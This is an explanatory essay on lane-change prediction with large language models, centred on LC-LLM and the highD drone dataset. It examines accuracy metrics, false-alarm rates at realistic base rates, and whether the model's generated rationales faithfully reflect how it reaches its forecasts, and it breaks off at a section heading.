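# Explaining driving intentions with large language models: lane-change prediction, generated reasons and how far to trust them

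## What is predicted, what is explained and what trust would require

An automated vehicle on a motorway has to forecast what the drivers around it will do. Since 2024 researchers have tried using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, partly because such a model can write out a reason along with its forecast. For example, a car in the right-hand lane may be closing on a slower truck while an automated vehicle, faster than both, comes up from behind in the lane to the left. The automated vehicle should slow down now if the car is about to pull out, but if the car is going to stay behind the truck, braking only disturbs the traffic behind. A language model on board might forecast "left lane change" and add that the truck ahead is slow and there is room on the left, so the car will overtake.

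The car in this scene is the target vehicle, whose next manoeuvre the system forecasts. The automated vehicle is the ego vehicle, and the added sentence is a rationale, roughly what a driving instructor would say. Whether to believe the rationale depends on what it is a statement about.

### The task and why early forecasts are hard

Most systems treat the forecast as a choice among three classes: keep lane, change left, change right. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) defines these classes exactly. For a prediction horizon h, such as four seconds, the correct label at time t is "left" if the target vehicle changes to the left lane between t and t + h, "right" if it changes to the right, and "keep" if it does neither. The predictor uses observations up to t to assign a probability to each label. Some systems also forecast a trajectory,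 a sequence of future positions. *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to predict both the class and the trajectory four seconds ahead.

Researchers call the label an "intention", which overstates what the data show. Much of the work relies on one set of vehicle tracks, which record where each vehicle went but not what its driver wanted. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, report hovering a drone beside German motorways at six sites and extracting the tracks of 110,000 vehicles, each visible for a median of 13.6 seconds. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, therefore date a lane change to the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the line, and work backwards to label the seconds before it. A driver who wanted to overtake but found no gap and stayed in lane is labelled "keep".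 *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), an analysis of US motorway traffic, describes the decision to change lanes as "impossible to measure".

The task is hard because a vehicle moves very little sideways at the start of a lane change. In a worked example from Peng and colleagues, the target vehicle is travelling at about 91 km/h, 21 m behind a truck travelling at 87 km/h. The forecast path puts it 6 cm to the right of its starting line after one second, away from the lane it is heading for. It is then 24 cm to the left after two seconds, 1.49 m after three and 2.69 m after four. One pixel of the highD video covers about 10 cm of road, so the shift after one second is smaller than a pixel. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) sets the start of a manoeuvre at 0.2 m from the lane centre,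 provided the vehicle keeps drifting the same way for at least half a second. By that rule, a vehicle that began this path in the middle of its lane would not count as changing lanes for most of the first two seconds.

Peng and colleagues conclude that an early forecast must rest mainly on the surrounding traffic, meaning the slow truck, the speed of the cars on the left and the space between them, but results from Kılınç and colleagues support this only in part. A rule based only on the target's sideways speed was the worst of their methods at horizons of three seconds or more. Adding the positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles helped their best model, an ensemble of decision trees, most at long horizons. Yet the target's own motion remained the strongest cue. At four seconds, a simple statistical model using only the target's forward and sideways speed and acceleration reached 91.0%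 accuracy averaged over the classes, compared with 94.5% for the best tree model, which also used data on six neighbours.

Part of the explanation is that "within four seconds" includes changes only half a second away. In the 2008 analysis, vehicles straddled two lanes for about four seconds on average, so a typical vehicle is already well over the line half a second before its centre crosses it. Detecting a lane change at that point is closer to observation than to prediction, and these easy cases raise the average.

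### Scoring a forecast

Precision is the share of a model's "left" forecasts that turn out to be left changes, and recall is the share of actual left changes that the model forecast. A model can score high on one and low on the other. Peng and colleagues tested an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, on lane changes three to four seconds away. For left changes, its precision was 95.3% and its recall 49.9%, so its "left" forecasts were almost always right, but it missed half of the left changes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Here it is 65.5%. Averaged over the three classes, the LSTM's F1 fell from 93.1% for changes less than a second away to 74.0% for those three to four seconds away, a drop that a single figure for the whole horizon would not show.

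These figures also depend on the mix of cases. Test sets in this field usually contain a much higher share of lane changes than real traffic, because experimenters balance the classes. highD itself has 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles, or about one for every twenty vehicles. The LSTM wrongly announced a change in 2.6% of the lane-keeping samples. A rough calculation can treat each vehicle as one sample and assume that 50 out of 1,000 change lanes. At the three-to-four-second range, the LSTM would then catch about 31 of the changes and raise about 25 false alarms. Nearly half of its warnings would be wrong, even though the same performance gave a precision above 95% in the balanced test.

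Researchers usually measure the accuracy of trajectory forecasts by average displacement error, the mean distance between forecast and actual positions over all time steps. Peng and colleagues use root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging so that large ones count more, and they compute it separately for sideways and lengthwise position. A forecast can miss a lane change completely and still have a small average error. If a vehicle drove the path in their worked example, a forecast that it would go straight on at exactly the right speed would have an average displacement error of only about 1.1 m.

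### From rules to language models

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, begin their history of the field with gap-acceptance rules, which assume that a driver changes lanes once the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind meet preset conditions. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022) traces the rule-based approach to a model that Gipps devised in the mid-1980s. Support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes from labelled examples, then replaced hand-set thresholds, and recurrent networks such as the LSTM added a memory of how the motion had developed. In *Situation Assessment for Planning Lane Changes* (2018), which addressed the related question of whether a situation is suitable for a lane change, the LSTM clearly performed best. Transformers, the architecture that language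 models also use, relate all moments of a track to one another at once; De Cristofaro and colleagues found theirs the best overall of three network types. Newer and larger models have not always been more accurate, though. The decision trees of Kılınç and colleagues, which train in under two seconds on a laptop, beat that transformer's published accuracy at every horizon from three to six seconds, though probably on a different selection of test cases. With a gap-acceptance rule, "the gap was long enough" is both the computation and the explanation. A trained network provides no such explanation, and language models are supposed to supply one.

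A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. To turn it into a lane-change predictor, Peng and colleagues write the scene out in words and numbers: how many lanes there are, where the target vehicle has been for the past two seconds, its speed and type, and the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. The model then continues the text, and the continuation is the forecast. It writes the class label and the coordinates of the future path in the same way as it would write any other words. In symbols, for an answer made of tokens T₁ to Tₙ,

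P(answer | scene) = P(T₁ | scene) × P(T₂ | T₁, scene) × … × P(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁, scene).

The order of the tokens matters for explanation. If the model writes its rationale before the class label, the label can depend on the rationale. The formula does not require this dependence to be strong, since the label can also depend on the scene, which may be enough to determine it. If the rationale comes after the label, it cannot have influenced the label, although it may still correctly describe what did.

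### Two claims in one sentence

The sentence "The truck ahead is slow, so the car will overtake" can mean that the driver will pull out because of the truck, or that the model predicted "left" because of the truck. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose the driver does pull out to pass the truck, but the model based its forecast on a slight leftward drift in the target's recent positions and would have forecast "left" even on an empty road. The rationale is then right about the driver but wrong about the model. It could also be right about the model but wrong about the driver. This would happen if the model relied on the truck, and would have forecast "keep" without it in the input, while the driver was making room for a vehicle joining from a slip road and gave the truck no thought. The forecast is correct in both cases, so precision, recall and F1 are the same.

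The two claims need different evidence. The first requires evidence about drivers. Traffic recordings provide a little of this in aggregate. In the 2008 data, the speed advantage of the neighbouring lane rose by about 1 m/s shortly before a lane change, which suggests that drivers respond to it, but this is little evidence about the driver of one particular car. The second claim requires experiments on the model. Manzour and colleagues give an example where the two are easy to confuse. A predictor may rely heavily on time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) even though the original reason for the manoeuvre was something else. Time to collision may only transmit the effect of a difference in speed earlier in the causal chain. They build a causal model to separate such roles, but say it does not prove real-world causes.

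Researchers working on simpler models faced the same choice earlier. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. They argue that choosing between the two common ways to compute these values depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or to the data. They looked at two examples, credit risk and biological discovery, and a different choice worked better in each. Sometimes only one option is available. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a technique for estimating the importance of inputs without access to the model, which can at best be true to the data. Anyone who has traffic recordings and finished rationales but cannot run the predictor is in much the same position.

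When a car explains its own driving, the claims are more closely related because the model that writes the reason also chooses the action, but they are still distinct. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) identify a "double promise" in sentences like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down": that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. They found a weak link between reasoning and action in the four driving models they tested.

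### Plausible, faithful, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces human readers, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A third quality is usefulness, which means that the explanation helps the person who receives it do better at some task, such as deciding when to rely on the forecast.

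A rationale can be plausible, faithful or useful without being the other two. A system that writes "slow truck ahead, so it will overtake" whenever a truck is in view, regardless of what its forecast depended on or how uncertain it is, gives a rationale that is only plausible. A second system writes "left, because the third sideways coordinate ends in a 4", and that digit is what tipped the output. This rationale is faithful, but it convinces nobody and gives a passenger nothing to act on. It would help an engineer looking for bugs, so usefulness depends on who is asking. A third system writes "because it is Tuesday" when its forecast is likely to be wrong and "because it is Wednesday" when it is likely to be right. These reasons are implausible, and the day played no part in the forecast, but an operator who learned the pattern would make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a similar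 case, in which an explanation highlights random words as "important" when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it even though it is false by design.

So improved performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. Human ratings are not evidence of it either, because raters who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. They can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparison with human-written reference answers, since these record what a model ought to have considered. They are also wary of a separate text generator that learns from examples of good explanations, because such training rewards plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

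How much this matters depends on what the rationale is used for. The ego vehicle's path planner needs only a forecast with a calibrated probability, so that lane changes forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Kılınç and colleagues show that a correction fitted on held-out data can improve calibration; for their tree model, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points. But an engineer who wants to know how the predictor will behave in the next scene, or an investigator asking why it failed in the last one, needs a rationale that accurately describes how the predictor works. For them, a plausible but unfaithful rationale is worse than none because it misleads them. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who is shown a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of how the software reached it.

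A direct way to test the claim about the model is to remove what the rationale names and run the model again. In the motorway scene, this means deleting the line about the truck. If the forecast stays at "left", the truck was not needed for it. One deletion is not conclusive, because two cues may each have been sufficient and the target's braking may still reveal the truck. Even a rationale that passes this test can mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that an explanation must also fit the way people interpret behaviour. The word "truck" may have changed the forecast only because trucks and left changes often occurred together in the training data, while the reader assumes the model understands overtaking.

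Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be completely faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose that researchers instead measure the degree of faithfulness, to find out for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, a lane-change predictor's rationales might be faithful enough when a slow truck is directly ahead but not when the road is clear.

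## LC-LLM: a language model that forecasts lane changes

Peng and colleagues posted their paper on LC-LLM in March 2024 and a much-changed second version that August. In the journal version, published in April 2025, they describe the work as the first attempt, to the best of their knowledge, to predict lane changes with a large language model. *SAM-LLM* (2025), which presents a later forecaster, also credits LC-LLM with pioneering the approach. Researchers had already used language models for self-driving cars. GPT-Driver, for example, used GPT-3.5 in 2023 to plan the self-driving car's own path. Peng and colleagues adopted its practice of having the model write out its thoughts before the answer, and used it to predict what other drivers would do.

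### The recordings

LC-LLM was trained on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Krajewski and colleagues made the 60 recordings near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Each lasts about 17 minutes and covers about 420 m of road with two or three lanes in each direction. A neural network located the vehicles in each frame, 25 times a second, and on average it placed their midpoints within 3 cm of hand-made labels, both along and across the road. The drone flew high enough that drivers hardly noticed it and so behaved naturally, and no vehicle hid another from the camera. The team flew only between 8 am and 5 pm in sunny, windless weather, and the roads are straight, so highD contains no examples of driving in rain, in darkness or on bends.

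Forecasting from these tracks is easier than forecasting from a moving car, because the car's sensors cannot see through a truck, while the drone gives the exact position of every neighbour in the picture. Krajewski and colleagues also smoothed the tracks using Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoothing, which passes over the whole track forwards and then backwards. The stored position and speed at any moment therefore depend partly on later detections, and a slight sideways speed in the "past" may already contain a trace of the coming lane change. This effect is probably small, but it could still matter because the early signs of a lane change are also small. It helps every model trained on highD, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

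### From a traffic scene to a prompt

Peng and colleagues turn each scene into a two-part prompt. The first part, which is the same for every scene, assigns the language model the role of an automated vehicle's prediction module, explains the coordinate system, which has its origin at the target vehicle, and sets the format of the answer. The second part describes the scene, including the number of lanes, whether the target is in the leftmost, a middle or the rightmost lane, the target's movement over the last two seconds, and the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions.

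In the paper's worked example of a vehicle behind a slower truck, the target is doing about 91 km/h in a middle lane. In the left lane, one car is 26 m ahead at 125 km/h and another is 13 m behind at 121 km/h. There are slower trucks to the right and a third truck 68 m behind. The car behind on the left gains about 8 m per second on the target, so it draws level after roughly a second and a half. The forecast path moves decisively to the left only in the third second, when that car has gone by. This timing makes the forecast sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on any such reasoning.

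The prompt includes a history only for the target vehicle. For each neighbour it gives a type, one speed and one distance, so it doesn't show whether the truck ahead has just begun to brake. The prompt lists neighbours within 200 m, but the drone's picture covers only about 420 m of road. When the target is near either end of the picture, some vehicles within 200 m were never recorded, so the road appears emptier in the prompt than it was.

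### Training the model to write forecasts

LC-LLM writes its answer in a fixed order. It starts with its thoughts, which list notable features of the scene and a potential behaviour. The researchers used hand-written rules to generate the training examples of these thoughts. The model then gives the intention as a single digit (0 for keep lane, 1 for left, 2 for right) and finally predicts the vehicle's positions over the next four seconds. Because of this order, the digit can depend on the thoughts, and the predicted positions can depend on both.

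Training adjusts the model so that it assigns a high probability to the correct answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −[log P(T₁* | scene) + log P(T₂* | T₁*, scene) + … + log P(Tₙ* | T₁*, …, Tₙ₋₁*, scene)],

where the starred tokens are those of the correct answer. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole correct text. The prompt's own tokens do not count towards it.

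This is the standard loss for language models, and it fits forecasting imperfectly. If the true sideways position after four seconds is 2.69 m, then 2.70 is an excellent forecast and 9.69 a terrible one, but the loss doesn't measure distance. It depends only on how much probability the model gave each correct token. The lane-change digit matters most to a planner, but it is one token among many and gets no extra weight. During training, the digit always follows correct thoughts, but in use it follows thoughts the model wrote itself, which may be wrong.

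Peng and colleagues started from Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A typical matrix in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. In the first version, B had 64 columns and A had 64 rows, so together they held about 655,000 numbers, or 2.5% as many. That version's training set held 144,000 samples, split equally among the three classes, and a smaller model with 7 billion weights took eight hours to train on eight data-centre processors.

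Without this training, Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.210, averaged over the three classes. Picking a class at random would score about 0.33, since the test has equal numbers of each, so the untuned model must have strongly favoured some answers regardless of the scene. In the first version, the untuned 7-billion-weight model also failed outright on 2,928 trajectories, and its lengthwise error after four seconds was about 54 m, compared with 1.2 m after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues had hoped to draw on the common sense and driving knowledge of language models, but Llama 2 could not apply any such knowledge to coordinates and speeds until it had been fine-tuned on many thousands of examples.

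### Accuracy

Peng and colleagues trained on the first 50 recordings and tested on the last ten. Frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of training frames in the test set. The test set has 24,000 samples, 8,000 for each class. The lane-change samples are spread evenly over the four seconds before the crossing, so each one-second interval can have its own score.

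LC-LLM reached a macro F1 (the average F1 over the three classes) of 97.1%, compared with 87.7% for the transformer baseline and 85.9% for the LSTM. The gap was wider for changes three to four seconds away, where LC-LLM scored 93.0%, the transformer 79.0% and the LSTM 74.0%. The "17.7% improvement" in the paper's introduction is the relative gain from 79.0% to 93.0%, in the interval where the baselines are weakest. Over the whole four seconds, the relative gain is about 11%. Peng and colleagues also report trajectory errors 64.4% lower sideways and 66.1% lower lengthwise.

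These margins are large, but the test is effectively smaller than its sample count because samples from the same lane change are not independent. highD contains about 11,000 lane changes, including those only partly visible in the footage. If the ten test recordings have a proportional share, all 16,000 lane-change samples came from about 1,800 lane changes, or roughly nine samples each. The lane-keeping samples are also relatively easy. Peng and colleagues took them only from stretches in which the vehicle never changed lanes, which excludes cars that are already edging over and will cross the line in five seconds, the kind a predictor is likely to get wrong.

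The baselines also deserve some suspicion, since Peng and colleagues built both themselves from published designs. Other researchers have obtained strong results on highway data without a language model. The decision trees of Kılınç and colleagues averaged 94.5% accuracy across the classes at the same four-second horizon. With classes of equal size, that measure should be close to macro F1, so the trees are within three points of LC-LLM, although on a different selection of cases. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports a macro F1 of 88.7% on highD for changes within three seconds, using a method that combines an LSTM with hand-built measures of risk and available gaps. Nobody can rank the three methods from these scores, because each team drew its own samples, and the mix of easy and hard cases affects the score at least as much as the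 method does.

### What the thoughts may have contributed

The first version of LC-LLM was trained only on the intention and the trajectory, and it produced explanations when the prompt asked for them afterwards. The 13-billion-weight model scored 90.6% overall and 81.3% at three to four seconds, only slightly above the transformer. A 70-billion-weight model did worse, falling just below the transformer at the longest range. Peng and colleagues suspected that they had too little training data for a model of that size. In the second version, which included thoughts in the training answers, the long-range score rose to 93.0%, while the baselines' scores did not change. The thoughts are the most conspicuous difference between the versions, which suggests that they helped, but the revision may have changed other things as well, so they may not account for the whole gain.

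Ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system and measure the loss, are better evidence. Peng and colleagues began with a prompt containing only the target vehicle's own data, then added the lane layout, the surrounding vehicles and the thoughts in turn. In the second version, the three additions together cut the sideways trajectory error by 10.64% and the lengthwise error by 29.57%. They call the thoughts' contribution "notable". In the first version, where the last step added only chain-of-thought statements, the three additions cut these errors by 22.65% and 67.85% and raised F1 by 19.08%.

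Even if the thoughts greatly improved the predictions, that would not prove the second claim in a rationale, about why the model predicted what it did. Training the model to write "the vehicle ahead is slower" might make it better at identifying slow vehicles in general, so it could give the right digit even without writing the sentence first. Testing this would require altering the thoughts in a trained model and checking whether the digit changes.

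Another ablation compared training on one task with training on both. When Peng and colleagues trained the first version's 7-billion-weight model on trajectories alone, its error was 0.54 m sideways and 2.03 m lengthwise. When they trained it on intentions as well, the errors fell to 0.48 m and 1.20 m. They take this as support for the idea that a high-level decision helps determine the details of the path. However, the bigger improvement was lengthwise, which is odd because a digit that stands for "left" gives little information about how far forward a car will travel. The extra task may have helped the model learn more generally.

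### Invented hazards

Dangerous situations are rare in highD's 16.5 hours of good-weather traffic, so Peng and colleagues also gave LC-LLM 240 hazardous scenes they had invented. These scenes address that gap, but they have no recorded outcomes, so LC-LLM's forecasts cannot be checked against what a driver did. A researcher can instead decide what a careful driver ought to do and mark the answer against that. The result then measures agreement with the researcher's idea of good driving rather than how well the model predicts real drivers, who often do something else in hazardous moments.

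Reading the model's text for invented scenes, as for any others, shows only whether the answer is plausible. Invented scenes would be more useful in pairs, which can be compared without a recorded outcome. If two prompts differed only in the speed of the truck ahead, a change in the forecast would at least show that the truck's speed affected it.

### How many alarms would be right

A rough calculation that counts each vehicle once overstates how often the LSTM's alarms, meaning forecasts of "left" or "right", would be correct on the road. A predictor runs continuously there, and the vehicle it tracks stays in its lane for nearly all of that time, so time is a better unit than vehicles for this calculation.

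Krajewski and colleagues recorded 5,600 complete lane changes in 45,000 vehicle-kilometres. At a mean speed of 100 km/h, that distance is about 450 hours of driving, and their own count of 447 hours confirms it. Each lane change has four seconds before it in which "left" or "right" is the correct answer, which makes 22,400 seconds or 6.2 hours in total. So the correct answer is a lane change about 1.4% of the time. If b is this base rate, r the share of lane changes the model catches and f the share of lane-keeping moments at which it raises a false alarm, then

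share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

LC-LLM caught 97.3% of the lane changes in the test and raised false alarms on 3.3% of the lane-keeping samples. Out of 10,000 moments chosen at random from ordinary traffic, about 139 would precede a lane change. At the same rates, the model would catch 135 of them and raise about 325 false alarms in the other 9,861. Only 29% of its alarms would be right, compared with about 98% in the balanced test.

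The same calculation for the other models changes their order.

| Model | Macro F1 (balanced test) | Lane changes caught | False alarms | Alarms right at a 1.4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.9% | 80% | 2.6% | 30% |
| Transformer | 87.7% | 86% | 8.6% | 12% |
| LC-LLM, first version (13B) | 90.6% | 91% | 10.8% | 11% |
| LC-LLM, second version | 97.1% | 97% | 3.3% | 29% |

The LSTM has the lowest macro F1 of the four models, but its alarms would be right about as often as those of the final LC-LLM, and far more often than those of the other two. LC-LLM misses only 3% of lane changes, compared with 20% for the LSTM. That is a substantial safety advantage, but a car that brakes at every alarm would brake needlessly no less often with LC-LLM than with the LSTM.

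The calculation assumes that the test's error rates hold for all traffic, although the lane-keeping samples leave out cars that change lanes a little later. Including those cars would probably raise the false-alarm rate, but some of the "false" alarms might be useful to a planner as early warnings. The calculation ignores alarms that name the wrong side and counts only lane changes that took place entirely within the picture. Counting all 11,000 would give a base rate of about 2.7% and make about 45% of alarms correct. The same method gives a base rate of about 2.6% for NGSIM, an older set of US recordings with denser traffic. The model is also likely to misjudge the same car for a second or two at a time, so the 325 false alarms might come from far fewer separate incidents.

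A developer can also change the threshold at which a forecast becomes an alarm. At the 1.4% base rate and with the same recall, false alarms would have to fall from 3.3% of lane-keeping moments to about 0.15% for nine out of ten alarms to be right. In practice, a stricter threshold would also lower recall somewhat. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* instead penalizes a missed lane change more heavily than a false alarm, because a miss may be more serious. This is reasonable if the car responds to an alarm by slowing slightly, but much less so if it brakes hard.

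### Speed

LC-LLM takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the LSTM or the transformer. The 13-billion-weight model took 26.72 seconds to process a batch of 32 scenes, while the LSTM took 0.011 seconds and the transformer 0.014. That averages 0.84 seconds per scene, but the whole batch finishes at once, and by then the forecasts are useless because they reach only four seconds ahead. Running one scene at a time would give an answer sooner, though probably not in less than 0.84 seconds on the same hardware.

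Each prompt also covers only one target vehicle, so an ego vehicle with six neighbours needs six forecasts. Because a language model generates its answer token by token, writing out the thoughts adds to the delay. Peng and colleagues suggest knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the large one. Faster hardware would also help. A small model that imitated only the digit and the path would be fast, but it would not give reasons, which were the point of using a language model.

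### Other roads

Peng and colleagues tested LC-LLM only on highD, which they name as a limitation. An experiment with a much smaller network gives some idea of what might happen elsewhere. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, without any language model, to forecast lane changes up to four seconds ahead from one second of positions for the target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. The German data came from exiD, drone recordings that include curves and slip roads, and the rest came from motorways in Hong Kong. They mirrored the Hong Kong recordings because traffic there keeps to the left. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

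| Training data | Tested on German data | Tested on Hong Kong data |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.44% | 71.94% |
| Hong Kong | 81.96% | 75.63% |
| Both | 86.29% | 75.95% |

The network trained on German data lost 13.5 points when tested on Hong Kong data. Even a network trained on Hong Kong data reached only 75.63% there, so nearly ten of those points were lost because the Hong Kong data were harder for this design, which its makers had originally tuned on highD. Training in the wrong place accounts for the rest, under four points, and the effect is about the same for a network trained in Hong Kong and tested in Germany.

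De Cristofaro and colleagues repeated the test using only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s, to check whether different traffic speeds explained the differences. They conclude that the differences persist, but their figures only partly support this. The German-trained network now came within a percentage point of the local one in Hong Kong (71.58% against 72.37%), while the Hong Kong network fell more than seven points short of the local one in Germany. Training on both datasets removed the problem in the main test, which suggests that varied data would help more than a separate predictor for every country.

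Harder traffic may be the larger worry for LC-LLM. Its 97.1% comes from straight roads in good weather, and the figure could drop well below that on a busy interchange even if the model transferred perfectly. Some of what a model learns from highD may also be specific to German driving. At three to four seconds, the transformer that Peng and colleagues used as a baseline caught 82% of right changes but only 62% of left ones, and the LSTM showed a similar gap. A likely reason is that German drivers must return to the right after overtaking, so an empty right-hand lane is a good sign that a car will soon move into it. It is a much weaker sign on a US motorway, where drivers commonly pass on either side.

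## Where LC-LLM's explanations come from

The highD recordings don't include reasons for what drivers did, so Peng and colleagues wrote a program to add them to LC-LLM's 144,000 training answers. The program uses the recorded scene and what the vehicle did next to fill in the "thought" that LC-LLM learns to write before its forecast. Because LC-LLM learns to imitate these thoughts, the program's rules largely determine which reasons LC-LLM can give.

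### The labelling rules

Each thought begins with a list of notable features. These include a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h, an acceleration above 0.4 m/s² and a truck less than 100 m ahead. The program also marks lanes as free or blocked. It lists the target vehicle as a truck only when that vehicle went on to change to the right, because trucks usually travel in the right-hand lane.

The list of features does not separate evidence that a vehicle will change lanes from the driver's motives for doing so. A vehicle drifting at 1.5 km/h from the middle of a 3.75 m lane would cross the line after about four and a half seconds, so the drift is a good reason to forecast a lane change, but it can't be the driver's motive for making one. A slow truck ahead could be both.

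The thought ends with one "potential behaviour", which the program picks from eight.

| Class | Potential behaviour | When the program assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Change to the left lane for overtaking | Slower vehicle ahead, target in the rightmost or a middle lane |
| Left | Change left to the fast lane | Target accelerates significantly |
| Left | Irregular left lane change | Any other left change |
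| Right | Change to the right lane for overtaking | Lane ahead blocked, target in the leftmost or a middle lane |
| Right | Change right to the slow lane | Target decelerates significantly or is a truck |
| Right | Irregular right lane change | Any other right change |
| Keep | Following and keep lane | Slower vehicle ahead |
| Keep | Normal keep lane | Lane ahead clear |

### What the rules take from traffic theory

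Peng and colleagues drew these reasons from earlier work, citing two established models of lane changing, one by Gipps (1986) and one by Hidas (2002). Gipps's paper, *A model for the structure of lane-changing decisions*, arranged the decisions a driver has to make before changing lanes into a hierarchy, so that simulated vehicles would behave logically. Overtaking a slow vehicle is a standard motive in this literature, so it is sensible to teach it to a model meant to explain motorway traffic.

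A program also has practical advantages over human annotators. Writing 144,000 reasons by hand would be very expensive, and a person looking at a track would also be guessing at the motive. The program applies the same standard every time, and many of its statements are much easier to check than free-form prose. If LC-LLM's output gives the speed of the vehicle ahead as 86.90 km/h, a short script can compare that number with the prompt and catch a mistake before anyone relies on it. Even the "irregular" label has some value, since it marks cases where none of the listed reasons fits.

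But the rules use only part of the theory. Gipps's model considers whether a lane change is necessary, desirable and safe, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A change may be necessary because of an approaching turn, for example. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* lists the driver's intended steering motion among Gipps's criteria. Safety depends partly on the follower, the vehicle that would end up behind the driver in the new lane. Hidas gave the follower an even larger role. *Development of Simulation-based Lane Change Control System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes his later model, which distinguishes three kinds of lane change by the gap to the follower. In a free change, the gap is already long enough. In a cooperative change, it is too short, but the follower can widen it in time by slowing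 down. In a forced change, the follower has to brake harder. MOBIL, a widely used model from 2007, counts the braking that a lane change would impose on the follower as a disadvantage.

LC-LLM's rules deal almost entirely with whether a lane change is desirable. They have no feature for a vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane and no category for a driver who needs to leave the motorway.

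### Reasons chosen after the outcome

Suppose a car is in the middle lane behind a slower truck. If it moved left within the next four seconds, the program writes "Change to the left lane for overtaking". If it stayed where it was, the program writes "Following and keep lane". The two scenes could be identical up to the moment of the forecast, because the program bases its explanation on what happened afterwards. The explanations are hindsight labels, which give a motive that would fit the manoeuvre the car made.

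This does not inflate LC-LLM's accuracy. The labels are in the training answers and not in the test prompts, so in the test LC-LLM has to write its thought without knowing the outcome. It does affect what the thought can show. Each of the eight behaviours belongs to exactly one class, so once LC-LLM has written "Change to the left lane for overtaking", it has already forecast a left change. The digit that follows only repeats this. If F stands for the listed features, B for the potential behaviour and I for the digit, then

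P(I | scene) = Σ P(F | scene) × P(B | F, scene) × P(I | B, F, scene),

where the sum runs over every possible F and B. In the training examples, the last factor is always 1 if B belongs to class I and 0 if it does not. A model can learn that easily, and if LC-LLM did, the forecast is settled by the time it chooses B. Sometimes it may be settled even earlier, because a thought that lists the target's being a truck as a notable feature already implies a right change.

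Finding that the digit depends on the thought would therefore be unsurprising, and it would explain little about why LC-LLM forecast a left change. It is harder to explain why the model chose the overtaking line. A researcher who tests LC-LLM by editing its thoughts would need to change the features and let the model write the behaviour line again, since changing that line directly would mostly test whether the model can copy.

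The program's reasons also do not require a language model. The rules produce a reason mechanically from a scene and a forecast class, so someone could attach them to the LSTM, or to the decision trees of Kılınç and colleagues, and get the same kinds of reasons in the same words. The trees' forecasts would then seem about as well explained as LC-LLM's, although the text would not be based on how the trees work.

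Some of the labels are doubtful even as guesses about drivers. A car that has just passed a truck and returns to the right at a steady speed, with a clear lane ahead, does not meet the conditions for either of the first two right-hand behaviours. The program therefore labels one of the most ordinary manoeuvres on a German motorway an "irregular right lane change". Another label, "Change to the right lane for overtaking", describes a manoeuvre that German law forbids in free-flowing traffic. A middle-lane driver who moves right from behind a slower car may instead be making room for someone faster or preparing to exit.

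Researchers still use hindsight to produce rationales, sometimes with more safeguards. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) trains a model to work out which lanes a traffic sign applies to. To make the training examples, a model first answers without help, then sees the correct answer, reviews its mistake and writes a revised explanation. A second model, the judge, tries to derive the answer from the explanation alone, which helps remove explanations that don't support their conclusions. The paper describes the resulting rationales as "causally faithful", but the judge tests only whether the explanation is enough to reach the answer. LC-LLM's thoughts would pass that test easily because they name the class.

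Explaining an answer in hindsight is also less of a problem for traffic signs than for lane changes. If a sign applies to lane 8 because it hangs directly above that lane, someone who knows the answer can find the correct reason in the picture. Knowing that a driver moved left does not reveal the driver's reason in the same way.

### The car behind on the left

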